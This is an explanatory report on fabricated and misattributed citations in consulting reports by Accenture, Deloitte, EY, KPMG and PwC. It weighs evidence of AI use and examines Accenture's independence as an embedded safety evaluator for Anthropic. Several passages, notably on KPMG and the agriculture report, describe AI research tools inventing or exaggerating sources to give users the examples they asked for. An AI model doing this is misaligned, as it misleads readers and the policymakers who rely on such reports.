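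If authors had used a model on the references in only 40 of the 200 reports, the same error rates would give 12 lists with errors among those 40 and about five among the other 160. The probability that a list with errors involved a model would be about 71 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for three priors and three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence in the list | Assumed ratio of probabilities, with a model to without | Result from a 20% prior | Result from a 50% prior | Result from an 80% prior |
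|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong year | 1.2 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| A real title with made-up co-authors | 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| A work confirmed not to exist | 50 | 93% | 98% | Over 99% |

A wrong year in a citation barely changes people's views on whether AI was used. If a cited work were confirmed to be invented, a sceptic and a believer would come close to agreeing that AI was used, unless the sceptic had a good reason to think that people invent references more often than the table assumes.

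The prior probability that AI was used has to come from something other than the errors. Accenture encourages AI use, which is a reason to set the prior higher, although half of the authors worked elsewhere. Raising it because GPTZero accused the firm, and then adding the flagged citations as evidence, counts the same evidence twice.

### What a cluster of 15 adds

Applying the rule once for every flagged citation can overstate the evidence. If each of the 15 errors were three times as likely with a model as without one, multiplying the ratios would give more than 14 million. Even someone who began with a probability of one in a thousand would end up practically certain that AI was used. With a ratio of only 1.2 for each error, the product would be about 15, so 15 wrong years would look like strong evidence.

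The calculation is wrong because it assumes that, once it is known whether AI was used, one error does not make another more likely. Errors in one bibliography are not independent in this way, because the same person may have compiled many of the references from the same faulty notes and against the same deadline. Note 62 gives a retrieval date of 15 October 2025, four weeks before publication, so the authors were probably still working on the list late in the process. Haste would produce several errors whether or not they used AI.

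It is safer to treat the cluster as one piece of evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of reference lists made with a model contain a cluster like this, compared with 2 per cent of other lists. Finding one would then be five times as likely if a model was used, which would raise a prior probability of AI use from 50 to 83 per cent, or from 20 to 56 per cent. A cluster makes an isolated accident less plausible, but the difference between 12 errors and 18 hardly matters. Different kinds of error in sections by different authors would add more evidence than extra errors of the same kind.

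GPTZero's automated search also makes the errors harder to interpret, because a search through many reports can find rare human mistakes. If only one human-made report in 1,000 had a reference list this bad, a search through 10,000 of them would still find about ten. The case for AI use depends on how that number compares with the number of equally bad lists the search would find among reports made with AI. The case would also be weaker if any of the 15 flags were false positives.

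### When both explanations are true

A faulty reference can involve both AI hallucination and human error, though Accenture presented them as alternatives. For example, a chatbot may make up the details of a reference, and a researcher may paste it in without checking the source. Deloitte Canada described a similar division of work after faulty citations turned up in one of its reports. It told Fortune (2025) that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations".

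AI-hallucinated citations could have survived review before publication. AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, argued that someone had almost certainly reviewed a faulty EY report, but not thoroughly enough to catch hallucinations. The agriculture report names two Accenture editors in the United States, but editors who check for clear prose and consistent spelling would find nothing odd about a well-formed reference to an article that does not exist.

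Accenture knew that its researchers could miss errors in AI output. In its experiment with MIT, the researchers had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. Fortune reported that some versions highlighted text that might be wrong or incomplete, to make the participants slow down and think. The experiment shows that the firm took the risk seriously in 2024, but it is not evidence of how anyone wrote the agriculture report a year later.

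An AI model can also be the source of an error when nobody on the project used one. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns in The Decoder of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems reuse a flawed report. If an author copied a false reference from an AI-written web page, the mistake would be human, and Accenture might find no evidence of AI use in its files. GPTZero would still be right that a model had generated the reference.

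Even proof that an author used AI would not show that AI caused the errors. The author could have found an article with ChatGPT and then typed the wrong year by hand.

### Records that would settle the cause

An AI-text detector could not settle whether AI was used. Alexios Mantzarlis, a specialist in online misinformation, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that detectors should be only one part of an investigation. A high score for the report's prose would not show how the references were produced, and the working files would be much better evidence.

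| Record | What would point to a language model | What would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and their edit history | Correct details change when someone pastes in a list that a chatbot has formatted | Correct details change as someone types |
| Reference-manager files | The stored record is correct, but a chatbot's version of it has the printed error | The program imported a record that already contained the error |
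| Logs from chatbots and AI search tools | The false reference appears in an answer before it appears in a draft | The reference is already false when an author gives it to the tool |
| Emails, notes and saved sources | An author sends colleagues references from a chatbot | A saved copy shows that a supposedly missing work exists, or an older document contains the same error |
| Accenture's review | It traces particular errors to AI output | It traces them to typing, copying or a database |

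The files would have to come from both institutions. Besides the four authors, the report credits a research assistant at IE University, and the two editors may have changed references late. Drafts from October and November 2025 would be especially useful.

Some of this evidence may be gone, since users can delete their chats and organisations often keep logs for a limited time. Missing logs would not rule out AI use, and neither would clean logs from Accenture's own tools, because someone could have used a personal account. Edit histories may last longer, but a reference that appears in a single paste could have come from a chatbot, a reference manager or a colleague's email. Investigators would need another record to identify the source.

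Accenture could release the relevant part of its review without publishing private emails or whole drafts. For each of the 15 flagged citations, it could state what the reference should have been, where the wrong details came from and which record shows this. It could also state whether the review covered IE University's files and the authors' personal AI accounts.

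## How does the case compare with those of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC?

Accenture is the fifth large consulting firm since October 2025 to face public evidence of false references in its work, after Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks. GPTZero counted a much smaller share of bad citations in Accenture's agriculture report than in the EY and KPMG reports, and a slightly larger share than in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Accenture is the only one of the five firms reported to have said it found no evidence of AI hallucination.

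### Deloitte's two government reports

Governments paid for both of the Deloitte reports, and GPTZero did not discover the errors in either.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 234-page review of its automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Deloitte had written the review under a A$440,000 contract. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book that his colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, had never written. In October, Fortune (2025) reported Rudge's comment that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret".

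Rudge went to the *Australian Financial Review*, whose reporters confirmed that the review contained other false sources and made-up quotations. The department's own check then found more than 50 suspect citations. Deloitte replaced them, apologised and refunded A$98,000, about 22 per cent of the contract. In the revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. But according to Shmatko and colleagues, the firm never accepted that AI had produced the false citations.

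GPTZero later ran its citation checker on Deloitte's review and reported 19 hallucinations among 141 citations, although its table lists 20. Those 20 entries name only 13 different works. The review cites one nonexistent Crawford book six times and a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" three times. No such judge exists, and the name combines those of Melissa Perry, a judge, and Natalie Cujes, an academic.

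The second case concerns a 526-page health plan that Deloitte Canada wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for C$1.6 million. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan contained false references. One cited a *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* article that nobody has found in the journal's database. Another named Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, as an author of a paper that she said did not exist.

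Tomblin Murphy suspected that Deloitte was using AI heavily. But the firm told Fortune that AI had supported only a small number of citations. It said that correcting them would not change the findings, and that it stood by its recommendations.

The Independent kept investigating, and *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that internal emails showed Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the site's findings. Deloitte therefore influenced its client's account of the errors as well as its own.

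### EY Canada's loyalty-fraud study

EY Canada's *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study from late 2025, covers fraud in loyalty schemes such as airline points. According to International Accounting Bulletin, EY's consultants in Canada had used it to promote cybersecurity services. GPTZero published its analysis on 14 May 2026, and EY then removed the study from its website.

News outlets gave different figures for the 27 references in EY Canada's study. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* reported that GPTZero had found 16 hallucinated references, or 59 per cent. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* reported that more than 70 per cent were fabricated, broken or incorrect. The higher figure probably includes four more sources that Raconteur said "may not exist online", which would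 bring the total to 20 of 27, or 74 per cent.

Some of the 16 are less certain than the word "hallucinated" implies. GPTZero's definition excludes dead links, but its explanation for several entries is mainly that the link is dead. GPTZero acknowledges that one of these, an article on the technology site BleepingComputer, may have been removed by the site. Other entries are harder to defend, including a citation of a report on loyalty schemes that the consulting firm McKinsey never published. GPTZero found the same false reference, with matching title and year, in a blog post from six months earlier. EY's authors may have copied it from there, by hand or with an AI search tool.

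The study also contradicts itself on the value of unused loyalty points. Its summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and states that customers leave 30 to 50 per cent of them unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. On page 10, it values the unused points alone at $200 billion. If both that figure and the 30 to 50 per cent share were correct, all points would be worth at least $400 billion.

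EY said it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication", according to Information Age. The company also mentioned its commitment to using AI responsibly, but did not say in the quoted statement whether the authors used AI for this study.

### KPMG's case studies

KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on its yearly study of customer service around the world, in October 2025. All 45 of the report's citations are in a section on how companies in different countries use "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero published its findings in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. The Decoder reported that UBS, the UK's National Health Service (NHS), Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them.

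According to GPTZero, five of the 45 citations are accurate, 28 refer to a real source but contain a reworded title or another false detail, and 12 are too vague or flawed to identify a source. Many readers saw a more dramatic figure. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, for example, reported that 40 of the 45 titles were fake.

That figure matches the 28 altered citations plus the 12 unclear ones. A "fake" title here is one that differs from the source's title, so the figure does not mean that 40 of the cited works do not exist. For instance, KPMG cited a page from the carmaker Škoda as "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT". Its real title is "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities", but a reader could still find the page.

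GPTZero classed only 16 of the 28 altered citations as hallucinations and marked the other 12 as "unsure". It said that, to be fair to KPMG, it had used a stricter definition than it does for academic papers. The share of bad citations is 36 per cent if only the 16 are counted, 62 per cent if all 28 are, and 89 per cent if the unclear ones are added.

The case studies in KPMG's report were a bigger problem than the titles. GPTZero alleged that roughly half of the report's factual claims were false, unsupported or credited to the wrong source, according to The Register's *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*. GPTZero compared the 33 sources it could identify with the claims they were meant to support. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. The report cited a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of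 AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were people. It also cited a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer to support its claim that AI agents assessed patients and predicted readmissions at NHS Greater Manchester, as Futurism's *Insulting Firm* explains.

Accurate citations did not always lead to sources that supported the claims. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinations led to a source that fully supported the claim, compared with one of the five accurate citations. The citation for the UBS example was accurate, but the article did not describe the kind of AI that KPMG said the bank was using.

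KPMG withdrew the report after several of the organisations said its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

### PwC's four Middle East reports

In July 2026 GPTZero criticised four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024, on AI, public services and electric vehicles. Only four citations across the reports met GPTZero's definition of a hallucination. One was for an article on air quality in Riyadh. The citation gave authors, a journal, page numbers and a DOI, but GPTZero found no trace of the article.

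Most of GPTZero's other objections concern claims that the cited sources do not support. One of the reports says China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the source it cites gives 3.58 million. Another cites a web page about product packaging laws for a claim about batteries. eWeek adds that PwC's evidence for an automation project at the bank JPMorgan was a post by a teenage blogger.

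GPTZero's most serious charge is that PwC appeared to have hallucinated a product called Citizen Pulse and its four government customers. PwC's *Transforming Governance* (2025) describes Citizen Pulse as an AI-driven way for governments to learn what citizens think of public services, and names Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. GPTZero checked the source for each country and found that none mentioned Citizen Pulse.

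The evidence of fabrication is stronger for the customers than for the product. GPTZero acknowledges that PwC Australia ran surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, including one in New South Wales, and that PwC has since taken the pages down. So the name was real, and someone may have misdescribed an old survey as an AI system used by four governments. Either a language model or a marketing writer working from an old brochure could make that mistake.

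PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". A new citation alone would not fix the Citizen Pulse passage. PwC would have to remove the statement or show that the four governments use the product.

### The six cases side by side

| Report | Paid or free | Citations flagged by GPTZero | Did the firm admit using AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, welfare penalties (2025) | Paid, A$440,000 | 19 of 141 (13%) | Yes, but not as the cause of the false citations | Corrected, A$98,000 refunded |
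| Deloitte Canada, health plan (2025) | Paid, C$1.6 million | No overall share reported | Yes, for a small number of citations | Corrected |
| EY Canada, loyalty fraud (2025) | Free | 16 of 27 (59%) | Not in its reported statement | Withdrawn |
| KPMG, customer service (2025) | Free | 16 of 45 (36%), or 28 of 45 (62%) with the "unsure" ones | No admission reported | Withdrawn |
| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024 to 2026) | Free | Four in total, including 2 of 17 (12%) in *Transforming Governance* | Not in its reported statement | Corrections to citations |
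| Accenture and IE University, agriculture (2025) | Free | 15 of 89 (17%) | No, Accenture said it found no evidence of AI hallucination | Correction promised |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Deloitte's Australian authors added a new footnote each time they cited a source, so one invented book counts six times, while a bad note in the agriculture report counts only once. GPTZero was also more lenient with KPMG than with academic papers, and it has not said whether it was equally lenient with the agriculture report, which has academic co-authors.

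The count also depends on who makes it. For the Australian report, GPTZero found 19 hallucinations and more than 30 citations with some kind of problem, while the department listed more than 50 as suspect. If the department was working from the same 141 citations, it flagged over 35 per cent of them, more than twice the 13 per cent that GPTZero counted as hallucinations.

The six cases do not show how common false references are in consulting reports, because GPTZero was looking for bad examples. It said in its EY investigation that it would publish its results one report at a time. Development Corporate, a business blog, reported in May 2026 that GPTZero had analysed more than 3,000 consulting documents and identified six reports with significant problems.

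Six in 3,000 would be one in 500, but that rate is unreliable because many of the documents may have had no references to check, and "significant" has no stated threshold. The six also include Deloitte's Australian report, which Rudge found, and GPTZero may have had results it had not yet published. GPTZero wrote in its PwC investigation that its work had exposed an industry-wide pattern of AI misuse. It has shown that the problem occurs at all of the Big Four, but not how widespread it is within them.

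### How Accenture's case differs

GPTZero's figure for the agriculture report is well below its figure for KPMG's, at 17 per cent against 36 per cent on the narrower count. The lower figure does not make the agriculture report more reliable, because that report has no data of its own. KPMG had its own survey, and all its citations were in one section of country examples, so the survey results could still be valid even if every example were false.

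Accenture would therefore find it hard to use Deloitte Canada's defence that the corrections do not affect the findings. That defence is more plausible for a review in which the consultants examined a client's system directly and cited books for background.

The cases also differ in who is best placed to dispute the claims. KPMG made claims about a large bank and a city's transport authority, either of which could tell a reporter if the claims about it were untrue. Many of the doubtful examples in the agriculture report concern unnamed cooperatives and a small network with two different names. Nobody has denied that the Mozambique pilot took place, but that is weak evidence that it did, because the people involved may never have heard of the report.

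Accenture shared authorship of the agriculture report with IE University, whereas in the other cases the consulting firm alone was responsible for the report. A university co-author might be expected to cite more strictly, and the agriculture report's notes are fuller than KPMG's, many of them with links and named authors. But shared authorship can also weaken checking if each institution assumes the other has done it. Neither Accenture nor IE University has said who was responsible for checking the references.

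Accenture's reply was also more definite than EY's or PwC's. EY said it was reviewing what had happened, and PwC said it was updating citations, but neither statement gave a cause. Accenture blamed human error, a claim that could be checked against its own drafts and records.

Both of the paid reports led to an admission that the firm had used AI, and none of the free ones did. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the reason may be that a government that has paid for a report can demand an explanation and withhold money, while readers of a free report have no contract to enforce. If a client had paid for the agriculture report, Accenture might have found it harder to refuse to explain how it reached its conclusion.

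The earlier cases help only a little in deciding what caused Accenture's errors. Deloitte Canada's admission shows that consultants do use AI for references, which makes the same explanation more plausible here, but it does not show what Obado and colleagues did. The EY, KPMG and PwC cases add little because the evidence of AI use in them also comes mainly from GPTZero's analysis of the finished text.

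### Why it keeps happening

The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) blames the business model of the Big Four, which it says have published hundreds of pieces about AI to win clients while pressing their staff to use AI to work faster. Accenture has encouraged its staff to use AI in the same way. GPTZero says some of them had been spending up to $1,000 a month on language models before the firm introduced a $29 monthly cap on many accounts for Anthropic's Claude in autumn 2026. Accenture describes the change as a new "funding approach", not a firm limit. The change came roughly a year after the agriculture report.

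The firms' review of their own work seems to matter more than pressure to produce free marketing. That pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because both Deloitte reports were expensive commissions.

Many of the faults in PwC's four reports have nothing to do with AI. *Transforming Governance* prints the same subtitle and paragraph on two different pages and uses one footnote number twice in a single sentence. Another report has no reference 5 and repeats three points word for word in a chart. Anyone who read the finished documents all the way through would probably have noticed. Paul Griggs, who runs PwC in the United States, told Business Insider in the same week that adding AI to a messy process only reveals how bad the process is.

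EY's study also contained errors, even though the firm credited it to two partners and a senior manager. KPMG's report came out in several national editions that were generally identical apart from the foreword and contact details, so more than one member firm published the same faulty examples.

Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in AB magazine, argues that traditional reviews fail because firms designed them to catch human mistakes, such as poor judgement or a wrong calculation. Reviewers also tend to assume that a computer's output is accurate, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This may explain how a neat reference to a nonexistent article gets through, but not how EY's $200 billion contradiction did, since a traditional review should find that type of mistake. Ghani notes that checking the figures would have caught it.

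The usual citation style in consulting makes sources harder to check. GPTZero notes that consulting firms often give only a title, a publisher or website, and a year, and attach notes to only some claims. A KPMG reviewer checking a reference such as "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025" would have had to guess which page the author meant. Full references with links would let a reviewer open each source in seconds, though the reviewer would still have to check it.

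The subject of the reports may be another cause. KPMG needed examples of agentic AI in many countries when few companies had much to show. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool, asked to find such examples, exaggerated its sources to supply them. The JR East example fits this explanation. KPMG wrote that the Japanese railway company was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the press release it cited dates from 2019 and does not mention AI.

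The agriculture report's references are also weakest where it describes how African farmers already use AI. Like KPMG's report, it needed success stories about a technology that was still new in the places it covered. An AI tool that tends to give users what they ask for can fill such a gap with false examples, but a consultant with a deadline may also make a small pilot sound like a proven success.

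## What is at stake for Accenture and for readers of the report?

About seven weeks before the accusation, Anthropic chose Accenture to examine the safety of its AI models from inside the company. Accenture therefore has more to lose from doubts about its published work than it did when the agriculture report came out. Readers risk repeating a false claim because a well-known firm published it. Coverage of the case does not report any lost contract or failed project resulting from the errors.

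### The work for Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes the role of embedded evaluators, who will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Outside evaluators do not have this access today. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases it, and talk to employees.

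The work includes red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour), alignment assessments (testing whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and tests of the safeguards against misuse. Embedded evaluators can also report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, then an independent British company, in January 2026, about two months after the agriculture report came out.

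Anthropic and Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this more firmly as a commitment. These sums do not show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet.

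$1 billion over five years is about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue. Yet its shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the announcement, Deccan Chronicle reported. Investors may have expected the role to attract other clients, in which case Accenture's reputation as a careful assessor is worth more to it than the work.

### Is Accenture independent enough?

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of 12 organisations that work on testing AI. The letter does not name Accenture, but Accenture does not appear to meet one of the letter's main conditions, that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

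In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's employees to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

| What the signatories want | What is known about Accenture's role |
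|---|---|
| The AI company does not own or govern the evaluator | Accenture is a separate listed company |
| No other significant business between the two | A joint business group and Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment |
| Funding that the evaluator can count on after unflattering findings | Anthropic funds the work directly |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Accenture is the first |
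| The same access as senior employees who do similar work | Access "comparable to an employee's" |
| Public findings, with redactions only for reasons such as security and privacy | No agreed rules on reporting yet |

Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum points to its own standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have begun to use, but agrees that far more work is needed.

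Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the forum's own members have ties to the AI industry. Many grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. One signatory, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs one of the forum's member organisations.

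These ties show how hard it is to find experts with no connection to AI companies, but they do not improve Accenture's position. A former job at an AI company can bias an evaluator, but if the evaluator's employer has a current contract with an AI company, the employer could lose business.

### What the errors imply about the evaluations

The agriculture report is weak evidence of how well Accenture will test AI models. Accenture's African business worked on it, and Faculty was not yet part of the firm. Red-teaming is also a different task that requires technical skill and persistence, and a team that is good at it might still produce a careless bibliography.

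Accenture's refusal to explain its review of the report is more relevant than the errors. Anyone can look up the report's references, but outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's models or question its employees, so they will depend on what the evaluators disclose about their methods. If an evaluation found "no evidence" of a dangerous behaviour but did not explain how the evaluators had looked for it, readers could not tell whether the model was safe or the test was superficial.

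Accenture's process for reviewing publications could also matter. If its evaluation reports went through the same checks as the agriculture report, a misdescribed test result could get through as the cocoa claim did. Stricter checks by Faculty would remove most of that concern, and Accenture could publish those checks without revealing anything confidential about Anthropic.

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the citation errors. The open letter and the articles by Stanciuc and Aswad came out before GPTZero's accusation, so their criticism concerns money and access, not the quality of Accenture's research.

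### Pressure to use AI

Accenture's AI courses, its promotion criteria and its 2025 layoffs give employees reasons to use AI. The Claude training announced in December 2025 would cover about 4 per cent of the workforce.

The coverage of the case mentions no published Accenture rule on how employees must check AI output before it goes into a report. The firm may have internal rules, but readers cannot tell what those rules require or whether the authors followed them.

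This pressure may have contributed to the errors. An employee whose promotion depends partly on AI use has a reason to give a chatbot routine jobs, such as finding sources or tidying a reference list. A manager can easily see how often someone uses a tool, but would have to repeat some of the work to tell whether that person opened each source. If the firm rewards AI use and doesn't check accuracy, employees may spend too little time verifying their work.

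There is no direct evidence for this explanation. It assumes that someone used AI on the references, but Accenture's review did not find that anyone had. Accenture's promotion policy also did not apply to the two authors at IE University. Sina does not give a date for the policy, and if Accenture introduced it after November 2025, it cannot have affected the report. The training could even have reduced errors if it taught employees to check references.

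Accenture could test the hypothesis by randomly sampling its reports from before and after the policy and having someone check the references without knowing when each report was written. A rise in errors would not prove that the policy caused it, since AI tools spread through most offices in the same period. Comparing teams with different incentives would be more informative.

### Who read the agriculture report?

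The report's publishers wanted it to influence policy. Eniola Harrison, who chairs IE University's Africa Program, said the report "charts a roadmap" for Africa. IE University had both the T20's digitalisation task force and the G20's task force on AI in mind, and said the report complemented the latter's agenda.

These descriptions come from one of the publishers and do not show that either task force used the report. The T20 made the launch an official side event, but that does not mean it endorsed the findings. The report also had little time to influence the summit, since the G20's leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025, ten days after the report's publication date.

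In January 2026, the report reached business readers through an article supplied to Creamer Media, a South African trade publisher. Publishers often run supplied articles with little independent reporting, so the article's publication does not show that anyone outside the two institutions had checked the research.

Neither Tech Times UK nor Sina names a government, donor or researcher who relied on the report. Some may still have relied on it, since officials can take a figure from a report for a briefing or funding proposal that never becomes public.

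### How a false claim spreads

EY Canada's loyalty-fraud study is the best-documented example of how such errors spread. Financial IT, a British financial technology magazine, published the earlier blog post with the same false McKinsey reference. The post claimed that more than $200 billion in loyalty points "sit idle each year", and GPTZero found nearly the same wording in EY's study. EY's name gave the claim more authority than a little-known magazine could.

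EY's study reached a much larger audience. The *Canberra Times* mentioned it in an article that more than 60 other Australian newspapers ran. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three cited the study.

The McKinsey reference passed from the magazine to EY, but the newspapers cited the study as a whole and the chatbots answered a different question, so GPTZero did not follow one false claim through all of these steps. It published the chatbots' answers to only one question, which shows that AI tools can repeat the study but not how often they do. GPTZero also found little sign that the study had attracted attention in Canada.

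Claims can change as they pass from one source to another, even when nobody invents anything. EY's study states that 72 per cent of loyalty programmes have reported theft or fraud, and credits the figure to a payment company on one page and to a fraud-prevention company on another. According to GPTZero, the figure seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. A reader of the study would not know that the finding was about eight years old.

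The study gives two different periods for another figure, an 89 per cent rise in fraud attacks. On page 11, the rise is between 2018 and 2019, which the cited source partly confirms, but on page 6 it is "since 2019".

AI search tools can speed up this process. A chatbot with web search may never receive a long report's endnotes, and usually nothing prompts it to open the sources listed there. GPTZero argues that these tools judge sources by different signals than people do, which makes the tools easier to mislead. A false claim on a famous firm's busy website is especially likely to spread.

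AI models probably spread false claims found through web search more than they spread false references from their training data. Topaz and colleagues found that models without web search rarely repeat fabricated references already in print. A model with web search, however, can copy a claim directly from even a new or obscure page.

### What this could mean for the cocoa claim

An error in the agriculture report's cocoa claim could become harder to detect each time someone repeats the claim. People ordinarily use reports by restating their findings and citing them. For example, a hypothetical development bank briefing might state that AI has improved the detection of cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, and cite Accenture and IE University.

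| Document | What it contains | Result of checking only its own citation |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 article | A study of cocoa in Africa, according to GPTZero | Not applicable, since it is the original study |
| The agriculture report | A claim about Colombia and Ecuador, citing the article | The article exists but does not support the claim |
| The hypothetical briefing | The same claim, citing the agriculture report | The report exists and contains the claim |

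The briefing would pass a check that its source exists and supports the sentence. An editor would find the mistake only by tracing the claim back to the 2024 article. The writer of the briefing could avoid the mistake by reading that article, which shows where the study took place, and citing it directly.

The promised correction would help people who open the new version but would not change old downloads, printed copies or documents that already repeat the claim. A dated list of changes would show people who used the first version which statements they need to remove. If Accenture replaced the file without one, they might not learn that anything had changed.

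Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI search tools repeat the agriculture report's errors. Researchers could ask several tools about AI and cocoa disease in Colombia, record which sources they cite, and ask again after the correction. News coverage would now complicate the test, since a tool might find an article about the error along with the original claim.

### Effects on clients, contracts and regulation

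The coverage does not report that Accenture has lost a client or contract over the errors, or that any regulator has acted. No client had paid for the agriculture report, so there was no fee to refund, unlike in Deloitte's Australian case. The rise in Accenture's share price came in September, so it does not show how investors reacted to the accusation in November.

Some effects would be hard to see, because clients rarely explain in public why they chose another firm, and a government that stopped relying on the report would have little reason to announce it. Effects on the Anthropic contract would be easier to see, since the public might learn if Anthropic changed Accenture's role, appointed more evaluators or required Accenture to publish its checking procedures. However, Anthropic could make any of these changes for reasons unrelated to the citations.
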